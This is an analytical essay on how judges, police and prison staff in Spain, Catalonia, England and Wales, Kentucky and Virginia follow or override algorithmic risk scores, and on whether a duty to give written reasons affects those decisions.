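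The direct evidence of what judges understand comes from one judge in the study, who tried repeatedly to find out what the score was based on and failed. He appears to be the study's co-author García Marcos, because AlgorithmWatch attributes the same complaints, and what looks like the same case, to Julián García, a former Basque judge who contributed to the study. His account is first-hand, but he is a critic of the tool, and other judges may have had more success.

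### A stalking case with a low score

The case concerned a woman whose ex-husband watched her from a bench in front of her home and rang the bell at night, waking her and her daughter. The stalking harmed the mental health of both. The woman had a history of protection orders, but the man had made no death threats, and she told police she did not fear for her life. The EPV-R rated the risk as low. García considered it high and granted a protection order.

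The scale gives heavy weight to weapons and physical violence, and this man's stalking added no points. The officers' answers are unpublished, but suppose they gave 3 points for intense jealousy and 1 point for each of five lesser items. The total would be 8, which is low, no matter how long the stalking had gone on.

Spanish criminal procedure law required García to assess the danger himself before granting the order. He could cite the earlier orders, the watching, the visits at night and the harm to mother and daughter, and explain why together they showed a continuing threat. He would have needed to write all of this even without a score. Valdivia and colleagues cite no rule that obliges a judge to rebut the score as well, so doing so might add only one sentence, noting that the scale does not count stalking.

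But a judge who doesn't know what the scale counts can't write that sentence. The judge in the study described how a defence lawyer can argue that the police themselves consider the risk low. Some judges have only an hour to decide on protective measures, so they have no time to read academic papers about the scale. Here, the lack of information was probably a bigger obstacle than having to write reasons. Sending judges the answer to each item would help with that, but a stricter duty to give reasons would not.

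Judges would find it harder to depart from a high score that seems wrong, because they would be blamed if the man then attacked. García's example is therefore weak evidence of whether judges also feel free to go below a score.

### Who produces a RisCanvi score

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. It now estimates five risks: self-harm or suicide, violence inside prison, breaking the terms of a sentence (by not returning from leave, for example), reoffending of any kind, and violent reoffending. A 10-factor screening version rates each risk as low or high. If any risk is high, staff move on to the complete version, which has 43 factors and three risk levels. For some violent offences, they go straight to the complete version. Staff should repeat the assessment every six months.

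*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes how the official manual divides the 43 factors among a team. A psychologist is responsible for 14, a lawyer for 13, and an educator and a social worker for 8 each. They must enter brief factual evidence for their factors, such as nine positive drug tests out of twelve in three months, and name its source. The system records who entered it. A validator, often the head of the team, then closes the assessment and can replace the level the computer calculated.

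Catalan staff therefore have to document the answers behind a score whether or not they accept the result. The rules that Martínez Garay sets out do not separately require them to explain a changed level. Even so, staff have changed only 3.2% of assessments, according to a 2021 newspaper article that she cites, and that figure is not broken down by direction, prison or reason. Validators can choose whichever level they think right, so they do not face the ban on downward overrides that keeps Spain's 5% rate low. The effort of justifying an override can't explain why Catalan staff make so few, unless the software requires a note that the manual doesn't mention.

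Like the Spanish and Polish rates, the 3.2% misses any disagreement that staff resolve by adjusting the answers behind the score instead of overriding it. Three Barcelona lawyers told Martínez Garay's team that prison boards often decide that a prisoner is ready for leave or a more open regime and then update the RisCanvi assessment to match. Many factors leave room for this because they require staff to make judgments, such as whether a prisoner gets angry over trifles. A Catalan government study published in 2023 found that prisons interpret some of the factors differently.

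### The 2024 audit

The Catalan government commissioned an outside audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024). The first rate below is the audit's false negative rate, the share of people rated medium or low among those who did what RisCanvi is meant to predict. The second is its false positive rate, the share rated high among those who did not.

| Risk | How often it occurred | False negatives, complete version | False positives, complete version | False negatives, screening |
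|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of a sentence | 0.6% | 56% | 24% | 100% |
| Self-harm or suicide | 1.6% | 51% | 12% | 89% |
| Violence inside prison | 13% | 44% | 21% | 72% |
| Reoffending of any kind | 30% | 81% | 6% | 40% |
| Violent reoffending | 7% | 72% | 10% | 84% |

For the first three risks, the auditors looked for incidents in the six months after each assessment. For reoffending, they used data on people who left prison in 2015, whom government researchers had followed for four to five years.

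Martínez Cristóbal presents the 100% at screening as the clearest example of RisCanvi's failure, but Dribia Data Research tested only the algorithm, not the procedure around it. A prisoner who scores high for any one risk at screening then gets a complete assessment of all five, which can still find a risk that the screening missed. Martínez Cristóbal also describes false negatives as prisoners whom the tool predicted to pose no risk, although it rated some of them medium risk.

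Treating medium as a warning changes the results considerably. For violent reoffending, the share of missed cases falls from 72% to 45%, while false positives rise from 10% to 31%. (Martínez Garay reproduces both sets of figures from the audit but appears to have swapped their labels.)

Of the 2,251 people with complete assessments in the reoffending data, about 152 returned to prison for a new violent offence. Roughly 42 of them had been rated high risk, as had about 208 people who did not return for such an offence. So about one in six people rated high risk returned to prison for a violent offence, compared with about one in eighteen of the rest. Martínez Garay concludes that a low rating is a good argument for giving prisoners more freedom, but that a high rating is a poor argument for restricting their rights. If she is right, written reasons would be most valuable when a court follows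 a high score, but a duty to justify only overrides would not require them in that case.

### Do judges follow the score because departing takes more explaining?

Martínez Cristóbal argues that judges defer to RisCanvi almost completely. He writes that a judge is free to reject a "high" rating but needs reasons and a high degree of certainty to do so, and comes under enormous pressure in case the prisoner reoffends. He bases his claim about deference on other legal scholars and does not count rulings.

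Martínez Garay's team did read rulings. Catalonia's four provincial courts, which hear appeals about prisoners' leave and regimes, had mentioned RisCanvi in 3,119 rulings, of which the team analysed 540. In most, the score was one consideration among several, and the courts very rarely refused leave mainly because of a medium or high level. The team gives no exact shares, but these findings are hard to reconcile with almost complete deference. Judges who departed from the score also had reasons readily available, writing, for instance, that RisCanvi counts past events that the prisoner can't change, or that the prison board works with the prisoner every day and knows better.

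Up to 2018, the Barcelona court relied on low scores in 68 rulings, using the same argument each time: that a low risk of reoffending should automatically lead to release on leave. A duty to give reasons evidently doesn't guarantee that judges think afresh about each case. Once a court has a standard paragraph, it can follow the score with almost no effort, and departing from the score would be just as easy if judges reused their criticisms.

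A court's decision can also depend on whether prison staff have updated the score. In at least two cases, the Tarragona court refused leave because staff had not reassessed the prisoner after a rehabilitation programme, so the latest score was old and high. The judges had to give reasons, and they cited the missing assessment.

The appeal rulings don't show what happens in the lower courts, where judges' decisions are unpublished. Written reasons also record how a judge justifies a decision, which may differ from what persuaded the judge. The three lawyers said that lower-court judges give RisCanvi great weight, especially when the risk level is medium or high. An appeal judge in Girona, whose court is the most critical of RisCanvi, said that some judges give the tool less weight because they don't understand it. Martínez Cristóbal instead expects judges to defer to a tool they can't check.

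Among people released from Catalan prisons in 2016, between a third and about half of those rated at low risk of violent reoffending had received parole, compared with 1% to 3% of those rated at high risk. This is at best suggestive evidence that boards and judges deferred to the RisCanvi score. The score also takes into account escapes, disciplinary records and failures to return from leave, which boards and judges would have considered without it.

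The best-documented consequence of departing from a RisCanvi score is an appeal. The rulings, the Girona judge and the lawyers all indicate that prosecutors routinely appeal when a judge grants leave or open conditions to a prisoner with a medium or high risk level. A judge who grants either can therefore expect a higher court to review the decision, whereas a refusal is reviewed only if the prisoner appeals. This gives judges a motive to follow these scores, even though they must write reasons either way. Nobody has measured how many prisoners are refused leave for this reason.

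## England and Wales: domestic abuse cases graded by the officer's own judgement

In domestic abuse cases in England and Wales, a police officer asks the victim a list of questions and then chooses the risk grade. No risk level is computed, so there are no overrides to count. The grades are still relevant to overrides, because an officer who overrides a score and an officer who grades a case unaided both rely on their own reading of facts that the form may have missed. Economists have compared such grades with later attacks, using about 154,000 incidents from one force.

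### The questionnaire and the three grades

Police have relied largely on DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence) since 2009. Its 27 questions include whether the incident caused an injury, whether the abuse is getting worse and whether the abuser has ever tried to strangle the victim. For most of them, the officer records "yes", "no" or "not known". Officially, a "high" grade means that serious harm could happen at any time, "medium" that it is unlikely unless circumstances change, and "standard" that no evidence points to it (Turner, Medina and Brown, *Dashing Hopes?*, 2019). Police refer high-risk victims to a conference of local agencies, which draws up a protection plan.

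Accounts differ on how much the number of "yes" answers matters. According to the BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* (2025), the score typically determines what happens next. The form's developers did suggest a threshold of 14 for high risk, but SafeLives, the charity that promotes the form, denies in *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* that referrals rely on a single number. For police, the national guidance in the College of Policing's *Risks and vulnerabilities* leaves the grade to the assessor. Officers often have little besides their own judgement to go on. In the force that Turner and colleagues studied, 19% of the forms had "not known" against every question.

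### Who reviews a grade, and which changes need a reason

Forces divide the work differently. In some, the officer at the scene completes the form and a specialist grades the case later. In others, the officer grades the case and a specialist checks either a sample of the grades or all of them. Police inspectors found that the share of cases graded high risk also varied, from less than 10% in some forces to more than 80% in others, according to the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics.

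Under the national guidance, officers or staff who are considering downgrading a case should make sure that "the rationale is clear". It has no matching sentence about raising a grade or leaving it alone, and does not require the rationale to be in writing. Unlike officers using Spain's VioGén, who may not lower the calculated level, police in England and Wales may lower a grade if they can explain why.

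This request affects reviewers more than the officer at the scene, who can choose "standard" at the outset without downgrading anything. Some forces send a case to specialists only if its grade is high enough, so a case wrongly graded "standard" may never reach anyone who would question the grade. Neither the College of Policing nor Turner and colleagues report how often reviewers change a grade or what reasons they record.

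The government has also begun to involve specialists earlier. In February 2025, domestic abuse specialists started work in five emergency control rooms under "Raneem's Law", named after a woman whose former partner killed her in 2018. According to the UK government's *Government response to Shifting the scales*, they advise on risk assessments and work with officers on the ground.

### Which forces have changed their method

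The College of Policing designed DARA (domestic abuse risk assessment) to replace DASH. DARA uses open questions and focuses more on controlling behaviour. Sussex, West Midlands and Humberside tried it first, in 2017 (Root, 2018, *Five forces to test new domestic abuse risk assessment tool*). The second group was West Midlands, Greater Manchester, Avon and Somerset, Kent and Bedfordshire (College of Policing, *Five police forces to test new tool to help officers keep domestic abuse victims safe*).

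Police chiefs decided in 2022 that all forces should adopt DARA, but 20 of the 39 forces that answered the BBC in 2025 were still using DASH. The BBC did not name those 20 forces. Some forces use both tools, with DARA at the scene and DASH for a second assessment (National Police Chiefs' Council, *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools*, 2025).

Officers choose the grade under DARA as well. The College of Policing reports that in a pilot, the proportion of officers who reached the same decision as a domestic abuse expert rose by 38%. But the expert may also be wrong about who will be attacked.

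Thames Valley Police worked with Tori Olphin, a data scientist and former officer, who developed an alternative that uses a much wider range of police data. The BBC does not report that the force uses it to grade cases. According to the NPCC, the College's position in August 2025 was that existing predictive models could not yet replace the interview with the victim or wholly replace professional judgement.

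### How well officers predict another attack

*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) is the most detailed study of the officers themselves. It finds that officers predict poorly, in some cases worse than chance. The description of the data and most of the figures below come from slides on an earlier version, *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024). The incidents were recorded by Greater Manchester Police between 2014 and 2019 and involve men and women who are or were partners. The outcome is another call to the police within 12 months about serious violence or a sexual offence. The comparison between officers includes only those with at least 100 cases.

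In earlier work on the same force, 1,917 of 16,203 cases led to a repeat attack, and officers had not graded 1,702 of those 1,917 as high risk, according to CEP. Grogger puts the officers' grades at 0.515 on the measure that Cohen and colleagues used for probation levels, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Together these figures imply roughly the following table.

| Officer's grade | Repeat attack | No repeat attack |
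|---|---|---|
| High | 215 | about 1,170 |
| Medium or standard | 1,702 | about 13,110 |

About 15.5% of the victims graded high risk were attacked again, compared with 11.5% of the rest. The grade therefore had some predictive value, but very little for a decision about who gets protection.

Turner and colleagues found a similar result, 0.544, in 41,570 first incidents between partners in a large, unnamed force. Officers there graded 3.7% of cases high risk, and those cases included 5.7% of the victims who later suffered serious harm.

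Statistical models do better than officers, but by less than the headline comparison suggests. CEP reports that a model using criminal histories could identify up to 1,234 of the attacks that officers missed, with an error rate as low as 6.1%. If that rate is the share of attacks among the cases the model left unflagged, the model flagged about 8,500 of the 16,203 cases, six times as many as the officers did. Turner and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having their model, which used only the DASH answers, give the same number of high grades as the officers gave. It would have found about 40 more of the roughly 1,800 victims a year.

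Criminal records seem to be a better source than the questionnaire. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that the questionnaire added little once a model had two years of criminal history.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

Effective protection can make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as closer supervision can in US federal probation. Researchers usually address this by studying cases assigned to decision-makers at random, but police forces don't assign officers to incidents at random.

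Grogger and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened without the intervention. They use a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates an intervention's effect for each type of case by comparing similar cases with and without it. They then remove that effect from the observed outcome. Suppose 100 victims received protection and 15 were attacked. If the method estimates that protection lowered their risk by 5 percentage points, about 20 would have been attacked without it, so five apparent false alarms are counted as correct warnings. In Grogger's slides, the correction raised officers' hits and reduced their false alarms, as expected, but their estimated skill was still fairly low.

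The method assumes that, among cases with the same recorded facts, officers choose effectively at random which to grade as high risk. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that some officers make good use of facts the questionnaire doesn't record. If those officers pick out victims in more danger than the records suggest, protection will look less effective than it was, and the correction will underrate the officers' judgement.

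This is unlikely to explain the whole result. In *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Black, Grogger and colleagues (2023) found that the protection triggered by a high grade had no discernible effect on repeat violence, whereas charging the perpetrator reduced it by about 40%. That estimate depends on a similar assumption, but a calculation from Turner and colleagues' data does not. Even if every victim officers graded high would have been attacked without help, officers would still have missed 59% of the victims in danger, because they gave so few high grades.

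### What officers give too much weight

To see where the predictions go wrong, Grogger compares two regressions. One estimates how much each DASH answer raises the chance of a high grade, and the other estimates how much it raises the chance of a serious repeat. If officers weighed an answer correctly, its two estimates would be about the same.

Officers generally overreact. A threat to kill the victim raises the chance of a high grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raises the chance of a repeat. The gap is 9.2 points for threats to the children and 8.4 for an injury to the victim. Grogger attributes this to salience, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most readily. But the regressions count all serious repeats alike. A more favourable reading is that an officer who hears a threat to kill may be thinking of murder, which is far worse than the other outcomes but too rare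 to affect the figures much.

A second pattern is representativeness bias, or giving too much weight to features that seem typical of the feared event. Rare warning signs such as strangulation or the use of a weapon made officers more likely to give a high grade, but common ones did not. Drug and alcohol problems, which appear in nearly 40% of incidents, predict further violence but had no effect on the grade, so many victims at risk went without protection. The 2026 paper adds evidence of categorisation and selective attention, in which people sort cases into rough types and notice only some of the facts.

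The questionnaire also misleads officers. They treat a "yes" to almost any question as a sign of danger, but for 13 questions a "yes" was associated with fewer repeats once the other facts were taken into account. Turner and colleagues found this for the question about threats to the children, where a "yes" was among the answers Manchester officers overreacted to most.

### Facts outside the form help some officers and mislead others

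Most importantly for overrides, Grogger and colleagues report that higher-skill officers use information the questionnaire does not capture to improve their predictions, while lower-skill officers use it in ways that make theirs less accurate. Skill here means predictive performance, so lower-skill officers predict worse by definition. They could have done so only because they misread the answers on the form, but the study finds that their use of the extra information made their predictions worse.

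An officer can sometimes find an important error in a DASH form just by looking up the abuser in police records. In Turner and colleagues' data, the force's own records contradicted 52% of the forms that listed no criminal history for the abuser.

More accurate officers may also get better answers from victims. In a preliminary analysis, Turner and colleagues found that the answers these officers recorded were more predictive. *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse* reports that victims' answers depend on which officer completes the form, most for questions about controlling behaviour and least for questions about physical injury. Differences in officers' skill would therefore still affect the grade if a computer calculated it from the same answers.

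### What this means for a rule on overrides

The Manchester results suggest that if officers could override a score because of facts it leaves out, some would make good overrides and others bad ones. The officers in Manchester had no score, however, and might have behaved differently with one.

In the earlier example, protection costs 10 units and averts a harm of 100. Suppose a skilled officer's upward overrides are right 30% of the time and an unskilled officer's 5%. Each override then gains 20 units on average if the officer is skilled and loses 5 if not. A burdensome rule that stops half of everyone's overrides does more good than harm only if unskilled officers make more than four times as many overrides as skilled ones. A rule that encourages overrides has the opposite effect, so the agency needs to know how many overrides come from each group to choose well.

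Grogger favours algorithmic prediction, partly because people in recent studies usually did worse when they overrode an algorithm's recommendation. But a minority of people may make overrides worth keeping, even if overrides make results worse on average.

### Could written reasons tell the two kinds of officer apart?

It would take a long time to identify the better officers from results alone. At the Manchester rates, an officer with 100 cases would have about 12 victims who were attacked again, and would have graded only one or two of those 12 high. Luck could easily double the number graded high or reduce it to zero. A supervisor could read written reasons immediately and see whether the officer had found a new fact, such as an unrecorded conviction, or had only repeated an answer already on the form.

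A written reason can be convincing without being a good one. "He threatened to kill her" sounds persuasive, but officers already give such threats more weight than the figures on repeat abuse support. "He has a drink problem" does predict violence, but it seems weak because it is true of so many cases. A supervisor with the same biases would approve the first reason and question the second. Written reasons might also show only which officers write well.

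No published study appears to have tested whether officers' written reasons show how well they predict risk. Such a study could start with the Manchester forms, because the version used there has a 28th item for other relevant information. Officers recorded such information in fewer than 17% of cases, but more often in cases followed by a serious repeat incident, so on average it was associated with higher risk. If the force has kept the text, readers who don't know the outcomes could sort the entries into new facts, repetitions and general impressions. Researchers could then check whether officers who tend to supply new facts predict better in their other cases.

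To test whether a duty to give written reasons changes the grades, a different study would have to compare stations that introduce the duty with similar stations that do not. It would also be worth telling officers in some of those stations what later happened to the victims, because officers who never learn which victims were attacked again cannot find out which of their reasons were wrong. Research in three forces, which Grogger cites, found that officers received almost no feedback and that few could recall any training specifically on risk assessment.

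## Bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia: judges and the recommendation attached to a score

In 2011 Kentucky's legislature attached a recommendation to the risk score that bail judges already received, without changing how the score was calculated. Researchers could therefore compare bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. The published evidence on VioGén and RisCanvi contains no such comparison. Kentucky's judges also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a very short one was enough. In Virginia, sentencing judges must explain some departures in writing but can make others without explanation.

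### What the Kentucky law required

After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant may leave jail before trial. With money bail, the defendant must post a sum before being released. Someone released on their own recognizance only promises to return to court, and someone released on an unsecured bond owes money only if they fail to appear.

The bail reform was part of the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 463*, a criminal justice law that took effect on 8 June 2011. Under the resulting section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the court "shall order the defendant released" on one of these two terms if the defendant poses a low risk. If the risk is moderate, the court "shall release the defendant under the same conditions" but must also consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. The section creates no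 presumption of release for high-risk defendants.

Kentucky's HB463 makes the risk assessment compulsory, as Preston (2011) explained in *Pretrial Release and HB463*, a commentary for the state's public defenders. But the law's presumption of release doesn't mention a score. It applies to a defendant who "poses low risk of flight", is likely to appear and is unlikely to endanger others. A judge who distrusts a low score can therefore avoid the presumption by finding that the defendant is a flight risk.

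The section does not require a written reason for that finding, but it does require a written order when a judge refuses to release a defendant under the bail credit. Defendants who stay in jail because they can't pay bail earn a credit of $100 a day towards it, and must go free once the credit covers it. A judge who refuses, for example because the defendant is dangerous, "shall document the reasons" in the order. The Kentucky Revised Statutes still tied the written order to the bail credit in January 2025.

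In the month the law took effect, Preston described how judges might avoid the writing requirement by raising bail. A judge who used to set bail at $5,000 might start setting it at $25,000 for the same offence. The defendant would then need 250 days in jail to earn release instead of 50, and in many cases the judge would never have to write anything. Preston advised defence lawyers to compare bail amounts before and after the law and challenge any such increases. This was a prediction, not a finding about what judges did.

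For some drug charges, including simple possession, the law did require judges to justify certain bail decisions in writing. If a conviction would normally lead to probation, the Kentucky Revised Statutes require release without money bail unless the judge finds that the defendant might flee or is a danger. Only a judge who refuses such release must give reasons in a written order. For other defendants, the same law created only a presumption of release.

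In ordinary cases, judges gave their reasons by telephone, as *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) describes. Within 24 hours of the booking, a pretrial officer called a judge and described the defendant and the alleged incident, and the judge decided within a few minutes. To override the recommendation, the judge only had to say something like "flight risk". The court data do not include these conversations, so nobody can count the reasons or check them against the cases.

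### A large change that faded

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the reform. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, and by more for those at low or moderate risk. More than half of the increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

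The share of defendants released before trial, with or without paying bail, rose only slightly. Many people who receive money bail pay it, so dropping the requirement saves them money but doesn't change whether they are released. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased.

Judges still often overrode the presumption. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, report that the median Kentucky judge overruled it about two-thirds of the time. Albright's figures for the first two years imply a somewhat lower rate. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. The recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points, so roughly 54% still had to pay or stay in jail. Her sample is narrower because it includes only first bail decisions and excludes offences for which the same law directed police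 to stop making arrests.

These rates are at least ten times Spain's 5%, and they reflect the recommendation as much as the judges. Kentucky recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants when judges were granting it to 32%. Albright calculates that recommending it only for scores below 4, instead of below 14, would have matched what judges already did. With that cut-off, the override rate would probably have been much lower even if judges had made the same decisions.

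It is unclear why the effect faded. Judges still had to state a reason in 2015, so if that requirement had deterred overrides in 2011, it should have kept deterring them, unless giving "flight risk" as the reason had become a habit by then. Kentucky also switched to a different scoring tool in July 2013, which judges may have trusted less. Or they may have stopped paying attention to the reform once it was no longer new.

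Kentucky later began releasing people automatically after some low-level arrests, without a judge's decision, so there was no override to justify. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, estimates that this programme cut the total time people spent in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

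### Separating the recommendation from the score

Agencies usually introduce a risk score and the advice on how to use it on the same day, which makes it hard to study their effects separately. In Kentucky, the score came first. Officers calculated it from a checklist, mostly of criminal history, and the judge heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation for the low and moderate levels but none for the high level. Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same.

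One of her comparisons uses high-risk defendants as a control group. If something else, such as crowded jails, had made judges more lenient that summer, high-risk defendants should have benefited too. Their rate of release without money bail barely changed, while the rate for everyone else rose by about 15 percentage points.

The other comparison looks at defendants near the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation of leniency and a score of 14 did not. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because judges also heard the word "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of those differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting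 that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had ignored it before, the 6.2 points would include the effect of hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how common this was, Albright uses the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that cutoff made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who newly heard the level reacted like the others, judges were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law. Correcting for the other 20% reduces the 6.2 points by at most 1.6.

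She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that such a person is low risk, so the label should add no new information.

| Group | Lenient bail without the recommendation | Increase due to the recommendation | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk cases | 31% | 15 points | about 50% |
| Cases near the moderate/high cut-off | 16% | 6.2 points | about 40% |
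| The same cases, corrected for newly heard risk levels | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanours with no risk factors | 66% | 14 to 15 points | 22% |

The weak point is the period before the law, which lasts less than three months because Kentucky had changed its scoring method in March 2011. The correction depends on noisy estimates for those months. Still, the jump in June is clear in the raw figures, and the result barely changes when Albright adds or removes control variables.

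*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the wider literature, concludes that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's 50% is compatible with this because it is a relative increase from a low starting point and concerns the type of bail set, not the number of people held.

### Protection from blame, or the trouble of explaining?

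Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. A judge who releases someone without bail looks careless if that person is then arrested for a serious crime. A judge who demands money bail rarely looks wrong, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done. In her model, the judge compares two expected costs and demands money bail when

*P(misconduct) × cost of a lenient mistake > P(detention) × cost of detaining someone*

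Once the legislature has recommended leniency, a judge can point to that recommendation if a lenient decision turns out badly. Judges therefore have less to lose from a lenient mistake, and in some cases they choose release instead of money bail. McLaughlin and Spiess model the same incentive as an extra loss for errors made against the recommendation, rather than a smaller loss for errors made in following it.

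Under the model, a recommendation that only conveyed information would have changed nothing in Kentucky, because judges already had the risk level. Decisions did change, so information alone can't be the explanation, but this doesn't establish that blame explains the change. Albright's wording has become more careful. The April 2025 abstract refers to reduced "liability", while the current one describes the results only as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

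Having to give a reason also makes an override more work, and that requirement began on the same day for the same defendants. Both explanations predict more leniency at low and moderate risk and no change at high risk, so the main result is consistent with both.

Giving a reason takes too little effort to explain much. In the earlier model, writing a ten-minute note moves the threshold by 5 percentage points. At that rate, five seconds of speech would move it by about 0.04 points. Yet the recommendation reversed around a fifth of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against the defendant (15 points out of 69). Effort could explain this only if an improbable number of judges had been almost exactly undecided.

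The content of the reason may have mattered more than the effort of giving it. The law allowed judges to hold someone as a flight risk or a danger, so a judge who wanted to jail a defendant briefly as a lesson would have had to give a court officer a false reason. Some judges may have been unwilling to do that. Others may have obeyed because the statute says "shall" and Preston was urging defence lawyers to appeal aggressively against judges who didn't change their practice. The risk of appeal, which Catalan judges also face from prosecutors, discourages departures from the recommendation and has little to do with public blame.

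Albright's results for different scores allow a rough check. Protection from blame matters more when misconduct is more likely. If following the recommendation spares a judge 20 units of blame after a bad outcome, the expected protection is 6 units for a defendant with a 30% chance of misconduct, but only 1 unit for a defendant with a 5% chance. Reluctance to defy the statute, or to give a false reason, would be about equally strong in both cases. The recommendation increased lenient bail by 14.8 percentage points for defendants with a score of 0 and by 10.1 points for those with a score of 13. This fits reluctance that stays constant slightly better than a motive that grows with risk. However, the data can't rule out that judges were already closer to releasing the safest defendants and so needed less of a push.

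Outside Kentucky, the evidence on the role of blame is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites New York judges who told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. In a larger example, David Hausman found that release rates halved after US immigration authorities removed the recommendation to release from their risk tool, though they changed its predictions at the same time.

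*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a 2025 study of pretrial hearings, found that judges also invoked scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions while coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A one-sided duty to give reasons would not cover these decisions.

Comparing drug charges with other charges could help separate the accounts. A judge who refused release on a possession charge had to write an order, while a few words on the phone were enough for a theft charge of similar seriousness and the same risk level. If having to write deters judges from refusing release, lenient bail should have risen more for possession than for theft. Albright's main results do not split the cases this way. The comparison would be imperfect because the law also aimed to keep drug offenders out of prison, which may have changed how judges saw them. It would still come closer to isolating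 the effect of written reasons than anything yet published on Kentucky.

### Race and the reason nobody recorded

Judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. According to Albright's slides on an earlier version of the study, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have received lenient bail if judges had followed the recommendations automatically, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Judges actually gave lenient bail to 36.7% of Black defendants and 46% of white defendants, a gap of 9.3 points.

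Much of this may reflect differences between judges. For every additional 10 percentage points in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the judge's response to the recommendation was 3.8 points smaller. If the recommendation raises the rate of lenient bail by 18 points for a judge whose defendants are 10% Black, this pattern implies a rise of only about 7 points for a judge whose defendants are 40% Black. The statewide gap would grow even if both judges treated their own Black and white defendants identically. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from public criticism in some counties than in others, but describes the evidence as suggestive.

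The Montreal AI Ethics Institute writes that the Kentucky tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release, but Stevenson found no effect on disparities in detention after accounting for regional differences in trends. The two claims can be partly reconciled because having to post money and staying in jail are different outcomes, and because Stevenson's adjustment removes regional differences that a statewide comparison includes.

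If a judge recorded a specific reason, such as that the defendant had just missed two hearings in another state, a reviewer could check it. Reviewers could also see whether judges required less evidence before calling a Black defendant a flight risk. The phrase "flight risk" alone allows neither check, and it is also a doubtful prediction. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that 79% of people released before trial came to court, as did 63% of those whom the assessment placed at the highest risk of failing to appear. Judges who apply the label to people at low or moderate risk will usually be wrong, unless they know something the score leaves out. How often they have such knowledge affects the quality of their overrides, which a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, has examined more directly.

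### Virginia: reasons for leaving the guidelines, none for ignoring the risk score

Virginia's sentencing guidelines give judges an advisory range for each felony, based on the offence and the defendant's record. The Code of Virginia requires a judge to file a written explanation with the case record only when the sentence is above or below that range. This requirement is mild, since a defendant cannot appeal on the ground that the judge failed to follow the guidelines.

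In 2002 Virginia added a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences for whom the guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. The legislature wanted to divert the quarter least likely to reoffend. If the score is at or below a cut-off, the worksheet recommends an alternative such as probation. The judge may decline the recommendation without giving a reason, because a sentence within the original range still counts as compliance.

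| Defendant's score | Judge imposes jail or prison within the range | Judge imposes probation instead |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | No reason needed | Written reason needed |
| At or below the cut-off | No reason needed, although the worksheet recommends an alternative | No reason needed |

A low score comes with a recommendation of leniency and also exempts a lenient judge from writing an explanation. In the earlier model, the effort of writing applies to probation only above the cut-off. If judges grant probation more often just below the cut-off than just above it, the recommendation may have persuaded them, or they may have been glad to skip the explanation. Comparing the two groups can't show which. In Kentucky, by contrast, the recommendation came with almost no paperwork.

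Virginia judges sentence within the guidelines in roughly four cases out of five, by the state sentencing commission's count, but give an alternative to fewer than half of the people whom the risk score recommends for one. They have to explain a departure from the guidelines in writing, but not a decision to refuse a recommended alternative. That may help explain the gap, though the two rates alone don't show that it does.

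The comparison can't support that conclusion. Virginia based its guideline ranges on the sentences judges had been giving, so most judges would stay within them without trying. Following the risk recommendation means doing something they were not already doing. Judges who disagree about a sentence can also both stay within a range, but each must either accept or refuse an offer of probation. And an alternative sentence needs a treatment place or a supervision programme. *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (2018), a survey of Virginia judges by Monahan, Metz and Garrett, found that a strong majority called the alternatives in their area inadequate at best.

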